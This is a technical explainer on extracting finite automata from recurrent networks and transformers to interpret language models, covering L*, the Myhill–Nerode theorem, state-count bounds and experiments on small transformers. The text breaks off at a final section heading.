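# Can automaton extraction help interpret large language models?

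## What is automaton extraction, and what would it say about a language model?

Automaton extraction is a family of methods for replacing a trained neural network with a finite-state machine that behaves the same or nearly the same way. A finite-state machine consists of a list of states and a rule for moving between them. If there are few states, a person can draw the machine and check it by hand, which nobody can do with the millions or billions of numbers in a network. If the machine is faithful to the network, its states describe what information the network retains as it processes its input.

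Researchers developed these methods on recurrent neural networks, mostly small ones that had learned artificial languages with a handful of symbols. Large language models are networks trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in ordinary text. Nearly all of them use an architecture called the transformer, which, unlike a recurrent network, does not carry a single state forward from token to token.

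### Three kinds of machine

A machine with two states, Even and Odd, can determine whether a string of a's and b's contains an even number of a's. It starts in Even, because the empty string has no a's. Each a switches the state, and each b leaves it unchanged. The machine accepts the string if it ends in Even and rejects it if it ends in Odd. On abba, the first a moves it to Odd, the two b's leave it there, and the last a returns it to Even, so it accepts. At each step, the state records only whether the number of a's so far is even, not the length of the string or the positions of the b's.

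This machine is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). It has finitely many states and reads a string one symbol at a time, moving to exactly one next state after each symbol. At the end, it accepts or rejects the string. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of University of Oxford lecture notes, defines a DFA as a tuple (Σ, Q, q₀, δ, F). Σ is the alphabet, Q is the set of states, q₀ is the start state, F is the set of accepting states, and δ is the transition function, which maps a state and a symbol to the next state. The set of strings a DFA accepts is its language, and a language that some DFA accepts is called regular.

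Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, adopted the yes-or-no verdict to avoid a more complicated output function. A Moore machine is a DFA that keeps the output function, so it gives an output at every state instead of only accepting or rejecting. For a chatbot, the outputs might be "answers", "asks for details" and "refuses". A Moore machine with only two possible outputs is an ordinary DFA.

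A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token. The closest machine to this is the probabilistic automaton (PDFA), a deterministic automaton in which each state has a probability distribution over the next symbol. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, add a stop symbol to the alphabet and require the weights at each state to sum to 1. The probability of a whole string is then the product of the weights along its path, times the weight of stopping. Suppose that in Even, `a` has probability 0.3, `b` 0.3 and stopping 0.4, while in Odd, `a` and `b` have probability 0.5 each and stopping has probability 0. The string `aba` then has probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.03, and every string with an odd number of `a`'s has probability 0.

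### When two prefixes share a state

How many states does a behaviour need? The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957, answers this for any language L. Take two prefixes, u and v. A distinguishing continuation is a string w that makes them come apart: of the two strings uw and vw, exactly one is in L. If there is no such w, the prefixes are equivalent. In symbols:

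u ∼ v  if and only if, for every w in Σ*,  uw ∈ L ⟺ vw ∈ L

where Σ* is the set of all finite strings over the alphabet. The relation ∼ sorts all prefixes into classes. According to the theorem, L is regular exactly when the number of classes is finite, and that number is the number of states in the smallest DFA that accepts L. This smallest DFA is also unique, apart from the names of its states.

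If a DFA for L reaches the same state after reading u and v, it accepts the same continuations after both, so u and v are equivalent. The DFA therefore needs at least as many states as there are classes. In the other direction, we can build an automaton with one state per class, in which the letter σ leads from the class of u to the class of uσ. These transitions are consistent because equivalent prefixes stay equivalent when the same letter is added to both.

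For the even-a's language there are two classes. The prefixes b and aa are in the same class, because any continuation puts both strings in the language or leaves both out. The prefixes a and aa are in different classes, because the empty continuation separates them. Balanced brackets do not meet the condition. Three closing brackets complete a string of three opening brackets but not a string of four, and the same argument separates every other pair of depths. There are therefore infinitely many classes, so no DFA accepts exactly the balanced strings at all depths.

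The theorem is useful for interpretability because the definition refers only to strings and verdicts, not to weights, layers or activations (the numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output). Two networks with quite different insides have the same states if they give the same verdicts. The definition therefore applies to a transformer as well as to a recurrent network, and even to a program whose source code is secret. For a language model, an experimenter first has to choose what counts as a verdict, such as the answer to one set question, the most likely next token, or the whole next-token distribution. The experimenter also has to choose which continuations to consider, because nobody can try them all. A behavioural state is then a class of inputs after which the model behaves the same under every continuation considered, so the states may change if the experimenter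 chooses different continuations.

### The L* algorithm

Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, showed how to find these classes by querying a teacher. Her algorithm, L*, uses two kinds of query. In a membership query, L* submits one string and the teacher answers whether the target accepts it. In an equivalence query, L* submits a complete automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton and the target classify differently. In automaton extraction, the trained network serves as the teacher.

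L* keeps a table whose rows are prefixes and whose columns are continuations. Each cell holds the verdict on the prefix followed by the continuation. If two prefixes have different rows, they must lead to different states. Otherwise, L* treats them as leading to the same state until a new continuation gives them different verdicts.

Suppose a network has learned the language of strings with an even number of a's. The table starts with one row, for the empty prefix, and one column, for the empty continuation.

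1. Membership queries on the empty string, a and b bring back accept, reject and accept. The prefix a matches no existing row, so it becomes a row of its own.
2. Queries on aa and ab bring back accept and reject. So a second a leads back to the row of the empty prefix, and b leaves the row of a unchanged. Every one-letter step from a row now lands on a known row, and a table with this property is closed.
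3. The algorithm reads an automaton off the table, with one state per row. It is the two-state machine described above.
4. An equivalence query follows. If the network really computes parity there is no counterexample, and the run is over after five membership queries.

Now suppose the network classifies strings with up to three a's correctly but rejects any string with four or more, perhaps because its training strings were short. The first four steps run as before and produce the same two-state machine. This time the equivalence query can return aaaa, which the machine accepts and the network rejects.

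University of Oxford gives a rule for using such a string. Step through the counterexample, and at each point replace the part already read with the row that the automaton assigns to it. At some point the network's verdict changes, and there the automaton has merged two prefixes that it should have kept apart. Here the automaton treats aa like the empty prefix. But aa followed by aa gets a reject from the network, while the empty prefix followed by aa gets an accept. So aa becomes a new row and also a new column. The resulting three-state machine still accepts aaaa, which makes the same string a counterexample a second time. It now separates aaa from a, with the single letter a as the distinguishing continuation. The finished table looks like this:

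| Prefix | followed by nothing | followed by a | followed by aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | reject | accept |
| a | reject | accept | reject |
| aa | accept | reject | reject |
| aaa | reject | reject | reject |

The extracted four-state machine counts a's up to three, then stays in the same state and rejects whatever follows. It accurately describes a network that fails to compute parity. The two extra states reveal the network's error, which tests on strings with three or fewer a's would have missed.

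Counterexamples also turn up when the network is perfect. Aparanji, in *Angluin's Algorithm for Learning Regular Sets*, uses L* on strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's, and that run goes through the counterexamples bb and abb. (Two parities need four states. Each further independent thing to track multiplies the number again.)

If the target's smallest DFA has m states, L* needs at most m equivalence queries, because each failed one adds at least one state. With counterexamples of length at most n, the bound on membership queries in the University of Oxford notes is about m² × (1 + |Σ|) + m log n, where |Σ| is the size of the alphabet. This is small for two letters and four states, but with a language model's vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound is about a billion queries for a machine of only 100 states. Any practical extraction must therefore start by reducing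 the alphabet.

Every pair of states in the table has a concrete continuation that separates them, so L* does not invent distinctions, provided the network classifies the same string the same way each time. It can easily miss some, though. Whether it does depends on the equivalence queries, which no real network can answer. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud point out in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning* that exact equivalence between a recurrent network and a DFA is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can settle it in every case. In practice, extraction replaces the equivalence query with a search for disagreements and accepts the automaton if the search finds none. The automaton's fidelity, meaning how often it agrees with the network, is always measured on some chosen set of strings.

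### Where the method came from

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time, and after each symbol it updates a vector called the hidden state: h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1}), where x_t is the current symbol. A DFA updates its state q_t in the same way, with q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, x_t). The hidden state holds everything the network retains about earlier symbols, so researchers asked whether the hidden-state vectors fall into a finite number of groups that act as states.

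Early methods looked for the groups directly. They divided the space of hidden vectors into regions, either by splitting each dimension into intervals or by clustering, and then tracked how the network moved between regions. The experimenter had to choose how finely to divide the space before extraction began. Splitting each of 50 dimensions into just two intervals already gives 2⁵⁰ possible regions.

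In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) instead used the network as the teacher in L*. They still divided the hidden space, but only to look for counterexamples, starting with a single region and splitting it when a concrete input showed it was too coarse. On networks trained on the Tomita grammars, seven small benchmark languages, the method recovered each correct automaton in under two seconds. For 36 of 54 networks trained on random regular languages, it extracted a DFA that matched the training language exactly. On some of the same networks, dividing each dimension of the hidden space in two often produced more than 60,000 states and did not finish within 1,000 seconds.

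Failed extractions are at least as informative as successful ones. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and scored 100% on its 40,000 training strings and on a test set of 2,000. Extraction never produced a usable automaton from it, and a 134-state candidate did little better than chance on the training strings. But extraction soon produced the counterexample 25.net, which the network accepted even though it has no @. This exposed a fault that the test set had missed.

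The same paper shows how much the extracted DFA depends on the method used to search for counterexamples. For a network trained on balanced brackets mixed with letters, a search guided by hidden states found ten counterexamples, and the resulting DFA tracked nested brackets to depth 8. A search using random strings found only two in the same 400 seconds, and its DFA reached only depth 2. That second DFA still agreed with the network on 87% of the training strings, which might have looked like a fair result by itself.

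Two years later, Weiss and colleagues extended extraction from verdicts to probabilities, which made states harder to define. A network's probabilities are real numbers and hardly ever match exactly, so under strict equality almost every prefix would be its own state. They therefore treated two probabilities as equal if they differ by at most a tolerance t. But equality within a tolerance is not transitive. With t = 0.1, 0.50 matches 0.58 and 0.58 matches 0.66, but 0.50 does not match 0.66. The tolerance therefore does not divide the prefixes into definite classes, and the algorithm has to choose a grouping. The result loses the uniqueness that the Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees for exact behaviour.

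The result can depend heavily on the tolerance, t. On one benchmark language, with t = 0.1, the algorithm accepted an automaton with a single state, whose most likely next symbol differed from the network's 37.6% of the time. With t = 0.05 and the cut-offs for rare strings removed, the automaton had 152 states and the disagreement fell to 9.3%. It would be odd to treat either number of states as the network's "real" one.

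For networks trained on small probabilistic automata, Weiss and colleagues recovered the original structure exactly. On six harder benchmark languages, from a set that included natural-language, software and biology data, tables of short symbol sequences imitated the networks better than the extracted automata did. The comparison was not quite even, because the tables had up to 186,601 entries while the automata were capped at 5,000 prefixes. Weiss and colleagues still concluded that such tables keep a strong advantage on natural language. They also noted that their algorithm would run on a transformer, since it needs only the output probabilities, but that the analogy with a PDFA does not hold for transformers.

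### What "the model tracks X" can mean

The claim that a language model tracks the parity of a's could mean at least three things, each requiring different evidence.

It could be a claim about behaviour, that the model responds to the continuations considered in one way after any prefix with an even count and in another way after any prefix with an odd count. These two classes of prefixes are behavioural states in the sense of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, and L* searches for them directly. The claim is compatible with almost any mechanism. For example, a lookup table with the right answer for every string of up to twenty letters would behave just like the two-state machine on those strings, but would contain no parity variable.

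The claim could instead be that the parity can be found inside the model. In a transformer, the usual place to look is the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer takes its input from and adds its output to. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as "even so far", from activations like these. If it succeeds on fresh strings, the parity is a decodable state, meaning that a probe can read it from the activations whether or not the model uses it. For example, a model that answers "even" to every string has only one behavioural state, but its activations still carry information about the letters it has read, and a probe with enough capacity could work out the parity from them by itself.

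The most demanding reading is that the model computes its answer from the parity. A causally used state is an internal variable that, when changed, changes the model's output as the hypothesis predicts. The standard test is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run to see whether the output changes. Take the strings abb, with one a, and aab, with two. If the activation at the third letter holds the parity that the model later uses, then copying it from the run on aab into the run on abb should change the answer from odd to even. If both strings are followed by another a, the same patch should change the answer from even to odd. Researchers who want to know how the model computes the variable, as well as where it is stored, look for a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components and connections claimed to carry out the behaviour.

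These readings are not wholly independent. If a deterministic model gives different outputs when the same continuation follows two prefixes, then something it carried over from the prefixes must differ, and that difference must have affected the output. So a distinguishing continuation is some causal evidence. In a recurrent network the evidence is fairly strong, since the hidden vector is the only thing carried over. In a transformer it is much weaker, because later tokens can draw on the activations at every earlier position, and what the model carried over may be little more than the letters of the prefix.

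The opposite inference, from the same behavior to the same internal representation, is even weaker. A model may behave the same way after two prefixes, whatever continuation follows, and still represent them completely differently. So a two-state automaton with perfect fidelity would not show whether the network itself has two distinct internal states.

An extracted automaton is first a claim about a system's behaviour, and whether it can support more than that may well depend on the system. A small transformer trained on a formal language, a pretrained language model and an agent built around such a model differ in how many strings an experimenter can test, whether the experimenter can inspect the activations, and how much of the behaviour comes from the model. So which of the three meanings can an extracted automaton support, and for which behaviours?

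## How many states would an automaton for natural language need?

The most ambitious target for extraction would be an automaton that reproduces a language model's next-token distribution after every possible text. Such an automaton exists, and its number of states is easy to calculate, but it is little more than a list of all possible inputs. A smaller automaton has to merge inputs into shared states, so the chance of a readable one depends on how many inputs can be merged.

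### The bound from the context window

A language model reads a limited number of tokens at a time, called its context window. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, so there are 50,257^1024, or about 10^4814, different full windows. A PDFA with one state for every possible context can reproduce GPT-2 exactly. Each state has the distribution that GPT-2 computes for its context. Each next token leads to exactly one new context, which is the old one with the token added at the end and, if the window was already full, the first token removed.

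In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) treat a language model with a vocabulary of size T and a context window of length K as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chain has T + T² + … + T^K states, which is 14 for T = 2 and K = 3. For this case, they trained a small GPT-like model on a string of 40 binary digits, ran it on the possible short contexts, and filled in the 14 × 14 table of transition probabilities. The corresponding table for GPT-3 has about 10^9632 non-zero entries, while the model's training data had about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens.

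The bound is correct but useless for interpretation, because no two contexts share a state. A GPT-2 with random weights would have the same 10^4814 states and the same arrows between them, but with different probabilities. Zekri and colleagues use the chain to prove general results, such as how quickly a model's output stops depending on the prompt, and those proofs don't require examining individual states.

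An n-gram model predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it, and Weiss and colleagues treat it as a PDFA whose states are the possible sequences of n − 1 tokens. GPT-2's window automaton is the same construction with n = 1,025.

### When two contexts count as the same

The Myhill–Nerode theorem merges two prefixes when no continuation separates them. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, carry this over to language models. Write M(x) for the model's next-token distribution after the string x. Then

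u ≡ v  if and only if, for every w in Σ*,  M(uw) = M(vw)

where the last equals sign can stand for exact equality or for some looser equivalence that the experimenter chooses.

As with recurrent networks, requiring exactly equal probabilities merges almost no prefixes. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9132 after "The capital of France is" and 0.9127 after "France's capital is". Hardly anyone would care about the difference, but it puts the two prefixes in different states. To share a state, they would have to match on all 50,257 probabilities, both immediately and after every continuation. Computers round numbers, so ties are possible, but the rounding is too fine to produce many. The number of states is therefore again close to the window bound.

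A tolerance t merges more prefixes but does not sort them into definite classes, because closeness within t is not transitive. Carrasco and colleagues give an example of how badly a tolerance can work. The alphabet has one letter, a, and the tolerance is 0.15. One model always assigns probability 0.5 to another a. The other assigns 0.4 when the number of a's so far is 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, with ever larger gaps, and 0.6 otherwise. The two models never differ by more than 0.1, so a one-state automaton describes both within the tolerance.

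Comparing the second model's prefixes with each other, however, gives a different result. The model gives the same probability, 0.4, after one a and after three a's. Appending two more a's to each brings the totals to three, which is on the list, and five, which is not. The probabilities are then 0.4 and 0.6, which differ by more than the tolerance. Because the gaps keep growing, the same method separates any two numbers on the list. The model therefore has infinitely many prefixes that are all distinguishable from one another, yet a single state is enough to approximate it, so there is no good answer to how many states it has within a tolerance of 0.15.

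Weiss and colleagues' algorithm chooses one of the possible groupings by splitting prefixes into groups whose members are all within t of each other, then splitting further until each symbol leads from each group to only one group.

Quantisation removes the need to choose by labelling each distribution independently. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals, and two distributions get the same label if every token's probability falls in the same interval in both. With κ = 3, the probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 all fall in the middle interval. Matching is transitive because two distributions with the same label as a third have the same label as each other. However, the boundaries are arbitrary, so 0.33 and 0.34 count as different while 0.34 and 0.66 count as equal. With a large vocabulary, the label also ignores differences among most tokens. If κ = 10, at most ten of some fifty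 thousand tokens can have a probability of 0.1 or more, and all the others fall in the lowest interval.

A similar method compares only the top-ranked tokens. Two distributions match if they have the same r most likely tokens, either as a set or in the same order. With r = 1, the automaton becomes a Moore machine that outputs the model's most likely token. This discards the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.99 counts the same as one that barely ranks first.

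Under either of these relations, the states are well defined. Carrasco and colleagues prove that the classes then form a single partition, which gives the smallest automaton, and that their version of L* finds it if the number of classes is finite and the equivalence queries are reliable. An automaton can need many states even when it has few possible outputs. Recognizing balanced brackets takes only two outputs, accept and reject, but infinitely many states. A context window makes the number finite, but it can still be large, depending on how much the model has to remember. For some simple tasks, we can count the states.

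### Brackets of bounded depth

Take strings of balanced brackets of k types, nested at most m deep. After a legal prefix, all that matters is which brackets are still open and in what order. This list is called a stack, because the last bracket to open must be the first to close. There are k^j possible stacks of j open brackets, so the number of live states (those from which the string can still end correctly) is

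1 + k + k² + … + k^m = (k^(m+1) − 1) / (k − 1)   for k > 1

One more state, the reject state, covers every prefix that no continuation can make valid. No smaller DFA recognizes the language. For any two different stacks, the closing brackets that complete the first do not complete the second, so they are a distinguishing continuation.

With three types of bracket and a depth of ten, the formula gives (3¹¹ − 1) / 2 = 88,573 live states. Each has one transition for each of the six bracket symbols, for a total of 531,438. A drawing with fifty states to a page would fill nearly 1,800 pages. Yet the behaviour can be explained in two sentences. Each opening bracket goes on a stack, and each closing bracket removes the one on top if the two match. The string is rejected if a closing bracket has no match on top, if more than ten brackets are open at once, or if the string ends before the stack is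 empty.

The memory requirement is also small, since 17 bits have 131,072 possible settings, enough to give each of the 88,573 stacks its own code. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) proves that recurrent networks can come close to this minimum. A general-purpose construction uses roughly one hidden unit per state of the DFA. Hewitt and colleagues instead store the stack itself, with a few units for each level of depth and a compact code for the bracket at that level. An LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, then needs 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m units, which is 50 for three bracket types and depth ten.

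They also work out a case closer to language, with 100,000 bracket types and nesting up to three deep, because clauses nested in the middle of other clauses rarely go deeper than that in natural text. A network with one unit per state would need 10²⁰ units, while the stack code needs 150.

No method can use much less memory, because any network that handles the language must distinguish the k^m stacks of full depth. A network with d units of p bits each has 2^(dp) possible settings, so dp must be at least m log₂ k. The necessary memory therefore grows only in proportion to depth, while the number of states grows exponentially. This result is about which networks exist, and how trained models handle brackets is an empirical question.

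### Twenty people in ten rooms

A stack at least has a simple order, but ordinary text often mentions many things that change independently of one another. For example, in a story about 20 people in a house with 10 rooms, anyone could be in any room. A reader who has followed the story knows where all 20 people are. A grid of 200 yes-or-no facts, such as "Ann is in the kitchen", can represent their locations, with one yes for each person.

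A flat automaton, which lists its states without any internal structure, needs a separate state for every combination of locations. With twenty people and ten rooms, that is 10²⁰ states. It cannot merge any of them, because any two arrangements put at least one person in different rooms, and a question about where that person is serves as the distinguishing continuation. "Ann went to the kitchen" changes one location in the grid, but the automaton needs an arrow for that sentence from each of the 10²⁰ states. A twenty-first person adds ten facts to the grid but multiplies the number of states by ten.

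Extraction with L* would never finish on such a story, since L* needs at least one row in its table for each state. The number of states is a poor measure of how complicated the behaviour is, because in a flat automaton it grows exponentially with the number of independent variables, even when each variable is trivial.

### Large state machines on real text

These counts are for exact descriptions. An approximate automaton might need far fewer states, and researchers have tried automata with tens of thousands of states on real text.

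Most of these machines are hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random from state to state and emits one word from each, and an observer sees only the words. Chiu and Rush (2020), in *Scaling Hidden Markov Language Models*, trained one with 32,768 states directly on text, without a neural network to imitate. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave the model as uncertain as it is, so lower is better. They used two standard collections of text:

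| Model | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram table | 141.2 | 234.3 |
| Hidden Markov model, 32,768 states | 116.0 | 158.2 |
| Small LSTM | 88.8 | 117.5 |
| AWD-LSTM (strong LSTM from 2017) | 57.3 | 65.8 |

An earlier hidden Markov model with 900 states had a perplexity of 284.6 on the Penn Treebank validation text, while a newer one with more states had 125.0, so the extra states helped a great deal. Perplexity was still falling at 65,536 states, the largest number tested, but each doubling helped less than the one before. These results are now old, and even at the time the hidden Markov model did worse than a small neural network.

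Part of the reason may be that the states had to record information about the latest word. To limit the computation needed for training, Chiu and Rush divided the states into 128 groups of 256 and let each word come from only one group. The latest word therefore fixes the group, which accounts for 7 of the 15 bits in the state. That leaves only 8 bits for everything earlier in the text, about half of what the bracket example needs.

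The number of states in a hidden Markov model also isn't directly comparable to the number in a PDFA, because after a given text a PDFA is in exactly one state, while a hidden Markov model generally spreads probability over several. Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that hidden Markov models are equivalent to non-deterministic probabilistic automata, some of which have no deterministic equivalent. A deterministic automaton that matched the 32,768-state model exactly might therefore need many more states, or might not exist.

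In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) derived a hidden Markov model from a pretrained language model, though not for interpretation. Their system, Ctrl-G, makes a language model's output satisfy a rule, for example that the text must contain the phrase "gets cold". The user supplies the rule as a DFA, which has three states in this example. For each possible next token, Ctrl-G needs the probability that the finished text will satisfy the rule. Computing this from the language model itself would require summing the probabilities of exponentially many continuations.

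A hidden Markov model makes the sum manageable, because what comes next depends only on its current state. Zhang and colleagues sampled 5 million texts from TULU2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and trained a hidden Markov model with 32,768 states on them. Ctrl-G then works backwards from the end of the text and computes the chance of success for every pair of hidden state and DFA state. While the text is being written, it chooses tokens according to

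p(token | text, rule) ∝ p_LM(token | text) × p_HMM(rule satisfied | text, token)

where LM is the language model and HMM the hidden Markov model.

In tests on story writing, every text from Ctrl-G satisfied its rule. We can learn little about the hidden Markov model from this, because Ctrl-G gives probability zero to any token that makes the rule impossible to satisfy. Human ratings are more informative. When continuing a story, 92% of Ctrl-G's texts satisfied the rule and scored above 3 out of 5 for quality, compared with 56% for GPT-4, which had the rules only as instructions. For filling a gap in a story, the figures were 79% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues also show output from a system that only blocks forbidden tokens, without looking ahead. When asked for a sentence ending in "in the park", it added the phrase to unrelated words, while Ctrl-G wrote a normal sentence that led up to it.

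A hidden Markov model with 32,768 states can hold enough about a 7-billion-parameter language model to estimate whether a phrase will fit in later, though the language model still supplies the wording. Zhang and colleagues call the hidden Markov model a "white-box approximation". It is white-box in the sense that a computer can calculate with it exactly, but it is too large for a person to read. It has about 2 billion parameters, and its transition table alone has 32,768², or just over a billion, entries.

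The multiplication problem applies to the user's rules too. If five one-token keywords must all appear, in any order, the DFA needs 2⁵ = 32 states to track which have appeared so far. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) applies the same combination to reasoning, with a DFA for the structure the reasoning should have and a hidden Markov model to estimate the chance of reaching it. There too, the hidden Markov model is used for steering, and its states have no interpretation.

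The vocabulary makes it difficult to extract an automaton that can stand in for the network. In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022) recorded the label probabilities that text-classifying recurrent networks produced after each word, and grouped similar ones into clusters, which became the states. They then counted how often each word took the network from one cluster to another. The result is a weighted automaton in which each word has a matrix that shifts weight between states.

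The transition counts are very sparse. One of Wei and colleagues' datasets, of news text, has 20,317 different words and 205,927 words in total. Because word frequencies are so uneven, about half of the 20,317 matrices are estimated from two or fewer observed transitions. With 40 states, the matrices would have 812,680 rows in total, and 205,927 observations could fill about a quarter of them at most. Wei and colleagues fill the empty rows with a guess that combines the word's transitions from similar states with some probability of staying in the current state. They also add a fixed probability of staying in the current state at every word, so that earlier context is not lost at once, though its influence still shrinks exponentially.

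These steps made the automata agree better with the networks than earlier methods did. But most of such an automaton may come from the filling rule rather than from observations of the network. Someone who traced a rare word through the diagram would therefore usually be reading the experimenter's assumption. A follow-up paper, *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), also identifies sparse transitions and lost context as obstacles.

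### What the count rules out

None of this proves that a language model has any particular number of behavioural states. A model needs 10²⁰ states for the house only if it keeps all 20 people apart, and one that mixes some of them up may need fewer. But an automaton can be too large to read with far fewer states than that. A model that can answer questions about a page of fiction very likely keeps track of at least ten independent yes-or-no facts, which already requires 1,024 states. Twenty such facts require more than a million.

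Even if an interpretation doesn't have to be exact, the evidence is against a small automaton capturing most of what matters in a model's whole behaviour. In 2020, machines with tens of thousands of states performed much worse than a small LSTM. Better training might close some of that gap, but a 32,768-state machine with excellent perplexity would be just as unreadable as the existing one. A readable flat automaton of an entire language model is therefore not a realistic goal.

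An automaton for a single behaviour can need far fewer states, because the number depends on the question. If the experimenter only asks where Ann is, and only Ann's own movements affect the answer, the 10²⁰ arrangements fall into ten classes. A guide automaton can also shrink the problem by removing most continuations from consideration. Small automata can do better than n-gram tables when the relevant information is simple but may lie far back in the text. Weiss and colleagues trained a network on an artificial language whose next-symbol probabilities depend on whether the numbers of 0s and 1s so far are odd or even. Their four-state automaton always matched the network's most likely next symbol, while the best n-gram table they tried, with n up to 6, failed to match it 18.9% of the time.

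The argument also doesn't rule out factored descriptions, which list the variables and give a rule for updating each one. The variables would be the 20 people's locations in the house example, or a stack in the brackets example. A factored description can be short even when the equivalent flat automaton is astronomically large. However, L* does not produce factored descriptions, so somebody has to propose the variables before behavioural tests can check them. For example, adding "Ann went to the kitchen" to the story should change the answers about Ann but not those about the other 19 people. This test can't distinguish a model that updates 20 locations as it reads from one that searches the story again for each question, because both would give the same answers.

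## Do language models update a state step by step, as an automaton does?

A transformer could track locations in the story about the house in either way, updating them as it reads or searching back when asked, because its activations at every earlier token remain available. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every token position read from all earlier positions, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. This design doesn't require the model to compress the earlier text into a single state and pass it from token to token.

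Passing a state along step by step would also be difficult for a transformer. Its layers run one after another, so a transformer with 12 layers has 12 consecutive steps to compute the next token, however long the text is. If each layer carried out one transition of an automaton, the model could process only 12 symbols. A recurrent network avoids this limit because it takes another step for every symbol. Yet transformers with few layers learn to match automata on much longer strings, so they must be doing something other than one transition per layer.

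### Shortcuts

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, call a solution a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the length of the string. They also require layers of reasonable width, since an enormous layer could memorise the answer for every string.

Parity needs only one layer. If each a is written as 1 and each b as 0, attention spread evenly over the four positions of the string abba gives the average, (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. The string has four letters, so the count of a's is 2, which the MLP maps to "even". The shortcut counts the a's once, without using the parity of the prefixes ab and abb as the two-state machine does.

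Its weak point is the last step, where the MLP has to give alternating answers for counts of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. There is no particular reason to expect an MLP trained only on counts up to 20 to get 21 right. Liu and colleagues found that trained shortcuts generalise poorly to unseen lengths.

Counting is not enough when the order of the symbols matters. Suppose three cups start in the order ABC, x swaps the first two cups, and y swaps the last two. The moves x, y, x, y produce the orders BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB. A transformer can reach CAB without going through the other three. Its first layer combines the moves into two xy pairs, each of which moves the first cup to the end. Its second layer combines the two pairs, and moving the first cup to the end twice turns ABC into CAB. Each additional layer doubles the number of moves combined, so 1,024 moves take ten layers.

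The same trick works for any finite automaton, because each symbol is a map from states to states and any two such maps combine into a third. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can therefore simulate every finite automaton on strings of length T with a number of layers proportional to log T. For many automata, the number of layers doesn't depend on T. These automata, called solvable, break down into counters that wrap around (parity is a counter that wraps around after 2) and memory cells that a new value can overwrite. The automaton that tracks shuffles of three objects is solvable. For unsolvable automata, such as the one that tracks shuffles of five objects, a fixed number of layers is not enough at large T unless TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of circuits that most researchers believe to be different, are the same.

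These results are about which networks exist. But Liu and colleagues also found that shallow transformers learned shortcuts through ordinary training on a wide range of automata.

### Automata extracted from small transformers

L* still works on a transformer that uses a shortcut, because the algorithm needs only the network's outputs. In 2024, two teams tried extraction on small transformers trained on regular languages.

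Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, trained BERT-type classifiers, which label a whole string instead of predicting the next token. They used 16 languages, including the Tomita grammars and the binary numbers divisible by 2, 3, 4 or 5. They considered transformers to lack the usual kind of state, so they first trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and then ran L* on that network. For the eight languages that the transformer had learned perfectly, the extracted DFA always agreed with the transformer. For three that it had learned fairly well, they agreed on 95% to 99% of strings.

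The transformer failed to learn the other five languages. For four of these, the DFA agreed with it on 69% to 76% of strings. For parity, they agreed on 99.6%, even though the transformer's answers were right only half the time. Perhaps the transformer gave nearly every string the same answer, which an automaton with one state can copy.

Some of the extracted automata had around 30 states when only a few were needed. For example, three states are enough to recognise binary numbers divisible by three. Zhang, Wei and Sun take the extra states as a sign that the transformer had memorised particular strings. They may be right, but the intermediate recurrent network agreed with the transformer on only 65% of strings for the divisible-by-three language, so many of the 30 states may come from the recurrent network.

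Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, raise a similar objection and query the transformer directly. They argue that a transformer's final activations depend on the whole string so far, and can therefore represent the state the automaton would have reached, even if the transformer never computed the states before it.

They trained one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols to output the state of a given automaton after each symbol, then extracted Moore machines from the transformers, with three training runs per language. For strings of only 1s, moves along a row of two or three squares, and brackets nested up to one or two deep, extraction recovered the correct machine exactly in all three runs, taking less than a third of a second each time. For strings that start with 1, it did so in two of the three runs. On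 parity, the transformers were accurate only on strings shorter than those in training. Near the end of strings of length 100, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers about half the time.

These conditions are favourable because the training data labelled the states. When Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on valid strings, which is closer to how language models are trained, the transformers did not learn the reject state. Language models also learn mostly from text that somebody meant to write, so an automaton extracted from one may be a poor guide to what happens after an impossible prefix. In a related workshop paper, *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers* (2024), Adriaensen and Maene trace some failures to saturating attention, which makes the transformer misrecognise the tokens that determine the state.

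### Two ways to track a shuffle

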